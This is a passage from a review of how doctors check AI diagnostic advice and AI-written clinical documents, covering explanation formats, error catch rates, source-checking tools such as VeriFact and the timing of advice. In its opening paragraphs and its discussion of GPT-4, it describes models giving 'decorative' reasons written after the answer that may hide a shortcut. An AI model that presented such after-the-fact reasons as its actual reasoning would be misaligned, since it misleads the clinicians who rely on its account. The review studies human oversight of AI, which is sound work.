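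*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that models' stated reasons often had less influence on correct answers than on incorrect ones, which it calls the correctness paradox. One possible explanation is that models answer easy questions correctly from several clues, so removing any one of them changes nothing, while on hard questions a small change can make the answer right or wrong. Whatever the cause, a hospital could not pick out wrong answers using faithfulness scores that measure this influence.

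Xu and colleagues call written reasons "decorative" if they do not drive the model's answer, and point out that decorative reasons may still help a reader check it. If a model writes that there is fluid at the base of the left lung, a radiologist can look for the fluid whether or not that finding affected the model's answer. But if the model used a shortcut instead, the text may not reveal it. Measuring how much written reasons help in practice requires experiments with users.

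### Text compared with heat maps

In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with AI advice. All had some training in reading X-rays, but none was a specialist radiologist. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The advice was right for 70% of the X-rays.

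Each participant read 80 films, 20 in each of four conditions: advice alone, advice with a heat map, advice with a written reason, and advice with both. The conditions came in random order. The same AI model chose the findings in all four, although the researchers told participants that each condition used a different model. The model chose the finding first and then generated a reason for it, in the style of the radiology reports it had been trained on.

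Accuracy across all the films did not differ reliably between the four conditions, but differences appeared when the researchers separated right advice from wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, participants with text alone were 7.3 points less accurate than those with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heat map alone. Participants judged only whether the suggested finding was present, so these are also differences in the share of wrong suggestions they caught. In 1,000 films with 300 wrong suggestions, users with text alone would miss about 22 more errors than users with text and a heat map.

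On average, participants nevertheless liked text best of the four, just ahead of the combination, and heat maps least. They guessed that the heat-map model was 17% less accurate than the text model, though the two were equally accurate. They spent 42.8 seconds per film with text, compared with 36.0 with advice alone.

### Right or wrong advice, good or poor explanations

Kayser and colleagues also asked whether the effect depended on the quality of the explanation. Three experienced radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. If the advice was wrong, they rated how well the explanation picked out findings that would be relevant to the suggested diagnosis. A real shadow on the lung could earn a good rating even if the AI had misinterpreted it. The researchers then split the explanations into a better and a worse half, which gives four kinds of case:

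| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Convincing | Confusing |
| Wrong advice | Misleading | Revealing |

In one case, the AI wrongly suggested that part of a lung had collapsed. The explanations were poor, and participants who saw them were more accurate than those who saw only the advice. In another case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs, but the explanations received good ratings and led participants to agree.

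Text had its worst effect in the misleading cases, where participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong advice than if they had seen no explanation. In the confusing cases, text did better than heat maps by 6.6 points and better than the combination by 5.7. Both results make sense if text simply persuades people to agree with the AI, which they did 67.3% of the time with text alone and 63.8% on average in the other conditions.

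Participants responded more to the quality of the other displays. In the convincing and revealing cases, where the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, combining text with a heat map raised accuracy by 6.3 points over advice alone and by 7.1 over text alone. A reader can compare the two parts of a combined explanation and spot a mistake if, for example, the text describes a shadow at the base of the left lung but the colour lies over the right shoulder. In the confusing and misleading cases, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

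Developers can use this grid before release. Experts could rate the explanations for a few hundred outputs whose correctness is known. If the explanations for wrong outputs rate nearly as well as those for right outputs, they are unlikely to help anyone tell the two kinds of output apart. A doctor can't use the grid on a patient, because she would need to know whether the advice is right to place the case in it.

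The evidence against text is moderate. Each condition had a decent number of decisions with wrong advice, about 510, but some effects were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making many comparisons. The benefit of combined explanations in the convincing and revealing cases remained significant. When the advice was wrong, the researchers report a reliable difference between text explanations and advice alone only in the misleading cases. Sánchez notes that the studies in that review did not directly test whether fluent language increases automation bias. This experiment comes close to testing that, but it used short sentences from a specialised model, not the long, polished answers of a current chatbot.

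### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

A newer experiment with longer reasons seems to contradict Kayser and colleagues. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients, using a short description and one or two CT or MRI images for each patient, and typed the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

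The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The first was a short answer of about 63 words, with little or no explanation. The second was a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a brief justification. The third was a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons, about 189 words long.

| | No AI | Short answer | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasons |
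|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| AI diagnoses that were right | – | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (points) | – | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
| Right diagnoses followed | – | 81.2% to 90.1% | 75.0% to 87.7% | 90.8% to 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | – | 25.0% to 30.6% | 63.3% to 80.0% | 30.4% |

The ranges arise because the researchers reported cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately. Only the 12.2-point gain from step-by-step reasons was statistically reliable. Radiologists who saw these reasons were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer.

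GPT-4 may have written its step-by-step reasons after its diagnosis. The published example first states that the patient probably has cancer that has spread from the eye, then lists the supporting findings. So the step-by-step format probably didn't show how GPT-4 reached its answer, although it gave the radiologists more to check.

### Whether the reasons helped radiologists spot errors

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons helped physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. The figures for wrong diagnoses don't support this when compared with those for the short answer. Radiologists followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses when given step-by-step reasons, and between 25.0% and 30.6% when given the short answer. They caught about 70% of wrong diagnoses in both groups.

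The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. The AI misdiagnosed four patients when it gave step-by-step reasons and five when it gave the short answer, so participants made only 92 and 120 decisions, respectively, about wrong diagnoses. The true difference in the share of wrong diagnoses they followed could be more than ten percentage points in either direction. Reliably detecting a fall in that share from 30% to 20% would take about 290 such decisions per group, before adjusting for correlation between decisions.

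Better advice explains part of the gain in accuracy. GPT-4 diagnosed one more patient in 20 correctly when it gave step-by-step reasons than when it gave the short answer. If radiologists accept about 90% of correct diagnoses, that difference could account for as much as 4.5 of the 7.2 points. Radiologists also followed correct diagnoses more often when they came with step-by-step reasons, which may explain the rest. Rejecting fewer correct diagnoses is a benefit, but it is different from catching errors.

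The radiologists also don't seem to have judged the diagnoses mainly by the reasons. When the diagnosis was right but the step-by-step reasons contained errors, they followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasons were correct. Many of them may have recognised the disease themselves and paid little attention to the reasons.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of unequal advice in two ways. The first was a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. After this adjustment, users' odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasons as with the short answer (P = 0.016), which favours their claim. But the model estimates accuracy over all cases, which can rise without any increase in the catch rate. It also can't fully adjust for which patients the AI got wrong,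 and a wrong diagnosis is easier to catch in an easy case than in a hard one.

The second analysis kept only patients for whom the diagnosis and the explanation were correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. Step-by-step reasons had no significant effect in this analysis. Spitzer and colleagues object that it excludes the patients for whom the AI's help made the most difference. That is true, but the help differed for those patients partly because the diagnosis differed, so the second analysis is the fairer test of the reasons. However, it has fewer cases and could easily miss a modest benefit.

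After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar characteristics, the advantage over the short answer was 7.0 points and no longer statistically significant (P = 0.081).

### Why ranked lists did badly

In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, a ranked list of diagnoses from an AI seems to have made radiologists more likely to settle on the first one too early, even though doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses to avoid doing that. Radiologists followed the first diagnosis on the list in 63.3% to 80.0% of the cases where it was wrong, more than twice as often as they followed wrong diagnoses in the other two formats.

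In the published example, a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in her right eye for several years had a mass behind the eye and many more in her liver. The correct diagnosis was melanoma of the eye. GPT-4 listed "metastatic carcinoma" first, followed by two other cancers and two inflammatory diseases, but not melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete even when it isn't, so physicians stop thinking of others. Similarly, in the sepsis experiment described earlier, physicians who saw several treatments tended to choose one of them even when all were poor.

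This doesn't explain every error. For three of the seven patients whose first listed diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second, and radiologists often chose the first anyway. GPT-4 calculated no probabilities for the five diagnoses, but its written justification for each may have made the order look better founded than it was. The right diagnosis never appeared below second place, so the last three entries added reading time without helping radiologists catch errors.

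The comparison with the other formats is still imperfect, because the list's first diagnosis was wrong for seven patients, compared with four or five in the other groups, and some of these errors may have been harder to recognise. For example, "metastatic carcinoma" is wrong for the woman with melanoma, but it is close enough to the correct diagnosis that a radiologist might well write it down without any AI.

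Lists of possible diagnoses can help doctors who would not have thought of the right disease. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Much of the benefit disappeared when the models produced biased responses, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. This is further evidence that longer reasons do not protect readers from wrong advice.

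### Physicians given wrong answers on purpose

Researchers can plant errors in a trial so that the number doesn't depend on how many the model happens to make. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises one such trial, in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictional patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with clinically significant errors. The physicians who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

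The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* examines whether trained physicians are vulnerable to automation bias even when they are free to ignore the AI. About 70% of participants in each group consulted it. If the other 30% were unaffected, the average effect on those who consulted the AI was about 1.4 times the difference between the groups.

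The trial shows only that physicians reason worse with wrong text than with correct text. It had no group without AI, so part of the difference may be because error-free suggestions helped. It also didn't compare wrong answers with and without reasons, so it can't show whether physicians accepted a wrong diagnosis because the text was persuasive or just because it came from ChatGPT.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

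Kayser and colleagues warn that written explanations cause overreliance, while Spitzer and colleagues recommend step-by-step reasons. These positions conflict much less when only wrong advice is considered, because neither experiment found that written reasons alone helped people catch more errors than the same kind of advice with little or no explanation.

Part of the remaining difference comes from what each team compared. Kayser and colleagues found text worse than heat maps, which Spitzer and colleagues did not test. Kayser and colleagues also showed the same advice in every condition, so the advice can't explain their results. Spitzer and colleagues let the advice vary with the format, as it would in practice. This is reasonable for choosing between products, but makes it hard to tell whether the reasons or the better diagnoses helped.

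The readers also differed in expertise. An experienced radiologist can check the image for a faint haze at the base of the left lung, but a student may be unable to see whether it is there and so has little choice but to believe the text. In the experiment with radiologists, many of the reasons also referred to facts in a description of about 55 words, such as the years of blindness, which anyone could confirm by rereading it.

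The quality of the text may also matter. Kayser and colleagues chose X-rays so that good and poor explanations were about equally common, and their model was wrong 30% of the time. GPT-4's diagnoses were right 80% of the time, and whenever a diagnosis was wrong, so was its step-by-step explanation. No wrong diagnosis therefore came with a correct explanation, which is the combination closest to the misleading cases in which text did the most harm.

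## Checking AI-written notes and answers against their sources

An AI diagnosis with written reasons gives the doctor one conclusion to accept or reject. Language models also write whole documents, such as visit notes, discharge summaries, draft replies to patients and answers to clinical questions. A discharge summary may contain 30 claims. A doctor who finds one wrong will usually correct it and keep the rest, so she has to find the specific claims that are wrong as well as decide whether to trust the document.

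Besides fabricating and omitting information, a model can distort it by changing the meaning of a real fact. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* gives an example from simulated primary care records. The AI's summary mentioned a decision to increase a patient's diabetes medication "due to worsening control". The dose had gone up, but only because the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether control was worsening. Clinicians make such mistakes too. The study's raters recorded 11 errors in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'.

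Respan (2026), a software vendor, quotes rates of 1.47% for fabrications and 3.45% for omissions in clinical summaries. Reviewers classed 44% of the fabrications and 16.7% of the omissions as major. Major omissions may therefore be about as common as major fabrications, although the two rates may not be percentages of the same total.

### How many errors clinicians miss

The most realistic evidence comes from a trial in a children's emergency department, posted as a preprint in October 2026 and summarised in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents that doctors either assembled from standard templates or corrected from a language model's draft. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

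Doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly. Even with so few errors, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A doctor who has just treated a child will probably notice if the note describes an examination that never took place. A wrong expansion is harder to notice because the record does contain the abbreviation. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, and either looks natural in a list of past illnesses.

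None of the final records for physicians contained an error the reviewers considered seriously consequential. But with only 58 AI drafts, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 5%.

Catch rates have been lower for draft replies to patients. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes these as factual errors or harmful omissions and reports that physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error.

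The lowest detection rate was for general medical information rather than a patient's own record. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians looked for fabrications in text by GPT-4o during simulated encounters. The clinicians detected 15.8% of the fabrications, and 13% of them found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

| Reviewers | Text | Errors | Share caught |
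|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctors | Discharge documents for children | Unsupported additions | 82% |
| Emergency doctors | Discharge documents for children | Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 27% |
| Primary care physicians | Replies to patients | Factual errors and omissions | About 33% |
| Junior clinicians | Medical information | Fabrications | 15.8% |

The rows differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the order makes sense. Doctors did best where they could compare the text with their own memory of the patient, and worst where they needed medical knowledge they may not have had.

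Hospitals can't infer these rates from how much doctors edit. In the emergency department, doctors changed 48 of the 58 drafts, yet 20 of the 44 errors remained. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that studies of AI-drafted replies still often measure message length and edit distance, which is how much the final text differs from the draft. A doctor can change both by rewriting a greeting while leaving a wrong dose in place.

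### Links to the record

A source link connects a sentence in the document to the passage that supports it. Clicking "cough for three weeks" might play the few seconds of the visit when the patient mentioned the cough, or open the nurse's note that recorded it. The doctor can then check one passage instead of the whole record, which is the kind of saving the verifiability argument requires.

Developers can create the links in several ways, and the order of the steps affects how much a link is worth. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* compares three for answers to questions about a hospital stay:

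- The model writes the answer and cites sentences from the patient's notes as it goes.
- The model writes the answer first and adds the citations in a second step.
- The software supplies a chosen set of sentences, and the model writes its answer only from those.

Adding citations after writing an answer resembles writing reasons after making a diagnosis, and the model may cite a passage that is on the same subject as a claim but does not support it. If the model instead selects sentences from the source first and writes only from those, fewer claims should lack a source, but the answer may omit more because it cannot include information from sentences the software missed.

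Links are most useful for catching fabrication. If a note contains "lungs clear" and the link leads to a conversation about holidays, the doctor can see the problem in seconds. A missing link is weaker evidence of fabrication, because she may have listened to the patient's lungs without saying anything aloud.

Distortions are harder to catch by following links to the source. If a note says "increased medication due to worsening control" but the reason is wrong, the link would probably lead to the entry that recorded the new dose. A hurried reader would see that the dose went up and move on without checking the reason. Checking against a transcript can also miss speech recognition errors. If the software transcribed "fifteen" as "fifty", the note and the transcript would agree, and the reader could find the mistake only by listening to the recording.

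Some true statements have no single passage to link to. For example, "No fever since Tuesday" depends on every temperature recorded since Tuesday. *DOSSIER*, an experimental fact-checking system, converts such a claim into a database query. It picks out the medical terms in the claim and gives them to a language model, along with a description of how the database is organised, and the model writes the query. A physician who can't read the query can still scan the rows it returns, in this case a short column of temperatures. This works for measurements and prescriptions that the hospital stores in tables, but not for a conversation about side effects.

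### Citations to the medical literature

Answers to clinical questions usually cite websites, guidelines or papers. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about such a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested the first two on a large scale with their SourceCheckup system. It splits each answer into individual statements, downloads every page the answer cites, and asks GPT-4 whether each page supports each statement. A statement passes if at least one page supports it.

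Across seven language models and 800 questions, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. About 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. These figures measure how often a reader who checked the cited sources would fail to find support. They are not error rates, because an unsupported statement may still be true.

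*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the preprint of the study, reports that models without web access often invented web addresses, and only 40% to 70% of their links led to a working page. Web search fixed this, but the cited pages still did not always support the models' statements. The automatic judge agreed with the consensus of three doctors on 88% of 284 pairs of statements and sources, slightly more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

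Unsupported statements also seem to cluster in the same answers. Answers in a sample from the preprint averaged 4.6 statements. If 30% of statements lacked support and were spread at random, only about one in five answers would be fully supported. For the models with web search, just over half of answers were. A reader who finds one unsupported statement therefore has good reason to check the rest of that answer.

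These models are now old, but the newer GPT-5 did not do much better on a related test. Ashoo cites a 2026 study that tested GPT-5 and other models and found that the evidence supported only 60% to 65% of the content in AI-generated medical assessments.

Doctors may not check whether the cited sources support an answer. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians in the United States and the Netherlands said they judged an answer partly by the reliability of the sources it listed, and that checking the references gave them a sense of security. Judging sources by their reputation would miss most of the failures that Wu and colleagues found, because reputation was rarely the problem. The websites that the models cited most included those of the Mayo Clinic and the US National Institutes of Health.

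An answer can be wrong even if all its citations are accurate. It might correctly cite one trial in which drug A prevented strokes and another in which drug B did, then recommend taking both, a combination neither trial tested. Ashoo points out that a physician may have to reconstruct the whole argument to catch this kind of error, and that there is little direct evidence on how often physicians succeed.

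### Automatic checks of each claim

Software can also compare the claims with the record and show the doctor only the doubtful ones. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a system that does this for discharge summaries:

1. A language model splits the summary into single claims.
2. It splits the patient's earlier notes into single facts and stores them in a searchable database.
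3. For each claim, the software retrieves up to 50 facts that are close to it in meaning or wording.
4. The language model compares the claim with those facts, labels it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed", and gives a reason.

"Not Supported" means that the facts contradict the claim or support only part of it. "Not Addressed" means that they don't mention it.

One AI-written summary described a 77-year-old man with an infection of the bile ducts. VeriFact found support for 27 of its 30 claims. It labelled "intubated due to worsening septic shock" as not supported, because the nurses had written that the breathing tube was for a procedure. A doctor could easily overlook this distortion, because the man did have both septic shock and a tube. VeriFact also flagged a history of heart muscle disease and a report of vomiting. It checks claims only against the facts it retrieves, so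 either flag could result from a failed search rather than a fabrication.

To measure VeriFact's accuracy, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, with three clinicians labelling each statement. On AI-written summaries, the best versions of VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of whole sentences and 88.5% of single claims.

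Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but they compare VeriFact's agreement with the correct labels to clinicians' agreement with each other. Two people who each make occasional mistakes will agree with each other less often than either agrees with the truth. If there were only two labels and clinicians erred independently, 88.5% agreement between them would mean each was right about 94% of the time, and 84.7% would mean about 92%. By this estimate, VeriFact roughly matches a clinician on whole sentences and does worse on single claims.

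High overall agreement is also easy to reach when most claims are true, because a checker that approved every claim would score well without catching any errors. The clinicians themselves seldom agreed on the unsupported claims, which are the difficult ones. When at least one of the three clinicians labeled a claim in an AI-written summary "Not Supported", their agreement was only 34%, about what a two-to-one split would produce.

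An AI checker can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the text. VeriFact used the same language model to write the summaries and to judge them. If such a model misreads "MS" as multiple sclerosis when writing, it may do so again when checking, and approve the error that the emergency doctors tended to miss. Checking also depends on the record being correct. If doctors have copied an old misdiagnosis from note to note, the software will find plenty of support for it.

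Performance may drop once a doctor edits the draft, because she may add something true that the patient told her but that appears nowhere in the notes. Chung and colleagues estimate that agreement on single claims could then fall from 88.8% towards 79.2%. The records also come from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012 and lack notes from ordinary wards, according to the updated data release, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026).

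Similar software can check answers to medical questions. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes tracing each claim back to a source document and correcting it if necessary. A simpler method is to have a language model look for contradictions within the text, as in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*. This could catch a note that lists a penicillin allergy and prescribes amoxicillin, but not a false statement that is consistent with the rest of the text.

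### Highlighting doubtful passages

The simplest way to display the results is to colour the claims that failed the check. Unlike the word shading described earlier, this colour means that a claim conflicts with the record, which is evidence outside the text that the doctor can open and judge.

As with low-confidence flags, the benefit of colouring the text could disappear if a clinician reads the uncoloured parts less carefully. VeriFact's published tests compare its labels with clinicians' labels, but don't measure whether clinicians who see the labels catch more errors.

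### Finding what is missing

Links and colours can only mark sentences the model wrote, so they cannot show what it left out. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact does not address omissions. A summary that fails to mention a patient's blood thinner could still have correct links throughout and a score of 100% supported.

To find omissions, the reader or the software has to start from the record and check whether each important fact is in the document. A developer could shade the parts of the transcript or chart that are covered in the note, so that the doctor can skim the rest for omissions. Most of the unshaded text will be irrelevant, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. In the VeriFact study, AI-written summaries of entire hospital stays had a median length of 164 words.

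A short list of items that should never be missing would be quicker to check. The protocol for a study of AI-written discharge documents, *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, counts it as an error when a document omits treatment instructions, warnings about side effects or risks, or follow-up appointments. Software could compare such items with the hospital's tables of prescriptions and appointments, without relying on a language model to identify what matters.

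Checking the record won't reveal some omissions either. C4TBH reports that researchers at Dartmouth found AI-drafted replies to patients often failed to ask relevant follow-up questions. For example, if a patient writes about chest pain and doesn't say whether she is breathless, the reply should ask. No source contains the missing question, so only a doctor who thinks about the patient's message will notice that it's missing.

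Doctors' edits to AI drafts can remove useful material. In a South Korean study described by JUCM, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases with and without AI drafts. Raters scored the unedited drafts at 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, the edited drafts at 4.23, and the notes physicians wrote alone at 4.03.

### The time it takes to verify everything

Labelling for VeriFact took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. At that speed, one clinician would need about 73 minutes to verify the 30 claims about the man with the bile duct infection. A doctor who knew the patient would be faster than the labellers, who had to search a stranger's chart, but she would have to be many times faster for the check to be practical.

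Drafting saves far less time than that. Clinicians who used AI drafts to reply to patients saved about 20 seconds per message, or 7%, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Thoroughly checking a five-sentence reply would cancel that saving if it took four seconds or more per sentence. In the South Korean study, the median writing time per note, including corrections, fell from 69.5 to 32.0 seconds. Physicians could hardly have compared every claim with the chart in that time.

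AI drafts may not save clinicians time. The Dartmouth researchers, who analysed 146,000 messages between patients and doctors, found that editing a draft can take longer than writing the reply from scratch. The scoping review of patient messaging found that clinicians needed to edit nearly all drafts and that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

Answers to research questions take longer to check. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, the models answered within seconds, but evaluating and fact-checking the answers took 10 to 30 minutes per review in one dataset and 15 to 60 minutes in another. Using the models could still be worthwhile if finding the answer by hand would take a day.

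Doctors can realistically verify only a few claims in a routine note, so the software should help them choose which ones. Verifying only the three of the 30 claims that VeriFact flagged would take about 7 minutes at the labellers' speed, and links to the relevant passages could shorten that considerably. Drugs, doses, allergies and follow-up plans are worth checking even when they haven't been flagged. Respan reports that a fifth of fabrications occurred in the plan section of the note, which determines what staff do next.

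Wrongly expanded abbreviations may have a simpler remedy. The software could print the original abbreviation beside each expansion, as in "multiple sclerosis (chart: MS)", so that the doctor sees at once that the expansion is a guess.

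## Timing, workload and training

A source link or heat map can help a clinician catch an error only if she looks at it while she is still willing to change her mind. Whether she does depends on when the advice appears, how long checking it takes, and what she knows about the system's mistakes. Hospitals and developers can often change all three without changing the model.

### Advice before or after the first answer

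Software can show its advice with the case, after the user has entered an answer, or as a second check after the user has finished the whole task. The main worry about showing advice immediately is anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to what one sees first. A radiologist who reads "Normal" before looking at a film may search it less thoroughly.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the timing of AI output with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight entered a provisional answer for each X-ray, then saw the output and could revise their answer. The software flagged a finding if the AI's confidence was at least 60%.

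| | Advice first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 62% | 66% |
| Right outputs rejected | 4% | 6% |
| Median time per film | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Films on which radiologists found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The two rejection rates cover only the findings on which radiologists tend to agree. The researchers took the majority vote of 10 to 13 radiologists as the right answer, but that vote is less reliable for vague findings.

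Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice rejected slightly more wrong outputs than those who saw the advice first, but also more correct ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished wrong outputs from correct ones, was about 2.0, compared with 2.1 for the other group. Answering first therefore seems to have made them less willing to follow the AI, but no better at judging it. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, those who answered first would catch four more errors and reject 18 more correct outputs. With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance.

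People who answered before seeing the AI's answer hardly used it, changing only 70 of 10,560 answers and accepting the AI's answer in about 5% of disagreements. They therefore probably caught errors at close to the rate they would have achieved without AI.

Anchoring was also weakest for findings that needed urgent care, where it would have done the most harm. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists reported it about equally often whether they saw the advice first (67%) or gave their own answer first (65%). For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into the urgent ones.

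Seeing the AI's advice first may have made radiologists more likely to want a colleague's opinion, a benefit that accuracy figures don't capture. When radiologists reported an urgent finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen the advice first wanted a colleague's opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% for those who had answered before seeing it. These figures are imprecise, but a second opinion could help because a colleague can correct the radiologist's mistakes as well as the AI's.

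### AI as a second check

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied eight professional sleep scorers as they marked arousals, or brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing and other signals. In two sessions, the scorers saw the AI's suggestions from the start. In two others, they first marked the recording without the AI, then went through it again with the suggestions. One session of each type included explanations, such as confidence scores and the signals that had most influenced the AI.

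The second check didn't make the scorers more accurate, as measured against a consensus of experts' unaided marks. Their average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false events, was 0.57 both before and after the check. They found more real arousals but also accepted false ones, and they seldom removed their own marks. Half of the scorers deleted nothing when they had explanations, and only one deleted anything without them. The display highlighted arousals that a scorer might have missed, which probably made additions easier than deletions.

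Scores did rise, from 0.42 to 0.56, when the researchers compared the marks with the hospital labels they had used to train the AI. One would expect this rise if the AI pulled the scorers towards the habits of the people who wrote those labels. Such an influence is useful to a laboratory that wants consistent scoring, but the higher scores don't show that the scorers caught more errors.

Kraft and colleagues conclude that a second check with explanations works best, about 30% better than one without. They calculated this figure by dividing the scorers' results by the AI's result on the same recording. Each type of session used a different patient, and the AI did worse on the recording used with explanations (0.66 against 0.75), which inflates the ratio. The scorers' results were 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without, a gain of about 13%. Some of that gain may come from the difference between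 the two patients.

The costs are clearer. Each recording covered about three hours of sleep, and the median session lasted as follows:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI from the start | 18 minutes | 36 minutes |
| AI as a second check | 38 minutes | 66 minutes |

Routine use might take less time, because the researchers had asked the scorers to engage properly with the explanations, and the scorers sped up as they got used to them. Six of the eight scorers preferred to have the AI from the start. However, one scorer finished such a session in five minutes by looking only at the places the AI had marked, and so would have missed anything the AI had missed in the rest of the recording.

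### When early advice works better

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) provides the strongest evidence for showing advice early. In the trial, 70 US physicians worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the physician's and comment on both. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered using ordinary reference sources, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise.

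Physicians scored 75% before they saw the AI, 82% when they used it as a second opinion and 85% when they saw it first. The three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically reliable difference. They also took slightly less time per case, 631 seconds against 688, but that difference could be due to chance.

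The AI scored 87% on its own, so almost anything that made physicians follow it more closely was likely to improve their accuracy. The trial didn't report separately how physicians responded when the AI was wrong, so its results are compatible with those from the veterinary radiologists. In both studies, users may have relied more on advice that came first. Relying more on the AI raises average accuracy if it is better than its users, but lowers the share of AI errors they catch whether or not it is better.

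Another weakness of a second opinion from a language model is that the doctor's answer can influence it. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases where the AI received the clinician's three diagnoses beforehand with 29 where it went first. The AI's supposedly independent list included all three diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had received them and in 3% of the others, even though the researchers had told it to disregard the clinician's answer. The false hints described earlier influenced language models in a similar way.

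Software can keep the doctor and the model from influencing each other by sending the model only the case, storing its analysis, and showing it after the doctor has answered. Their agreement would then be better evidence that the diagnosis is right.

It's unclear how much of the benefit came from the structured comparison. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in an earlier trial with the same cases, physicians with an ordinary chatbot scored 76% and those without it 74%, even though the chatbot alone did far better. Everett and colleagues credit their design for the larger gain in their trial. But 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in Everett's, so experience may explain part of the difference.

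### Making users think before they accept advice

Asking users for their own answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing software so that people must think before they can accept advice. Other forms make users wait while the advice loads, or show it only on request. *To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the best-known experiment, compared three forcing designs with simple explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the forcing designs reduced overreliance more than the explanations did, but that participants liked them less.

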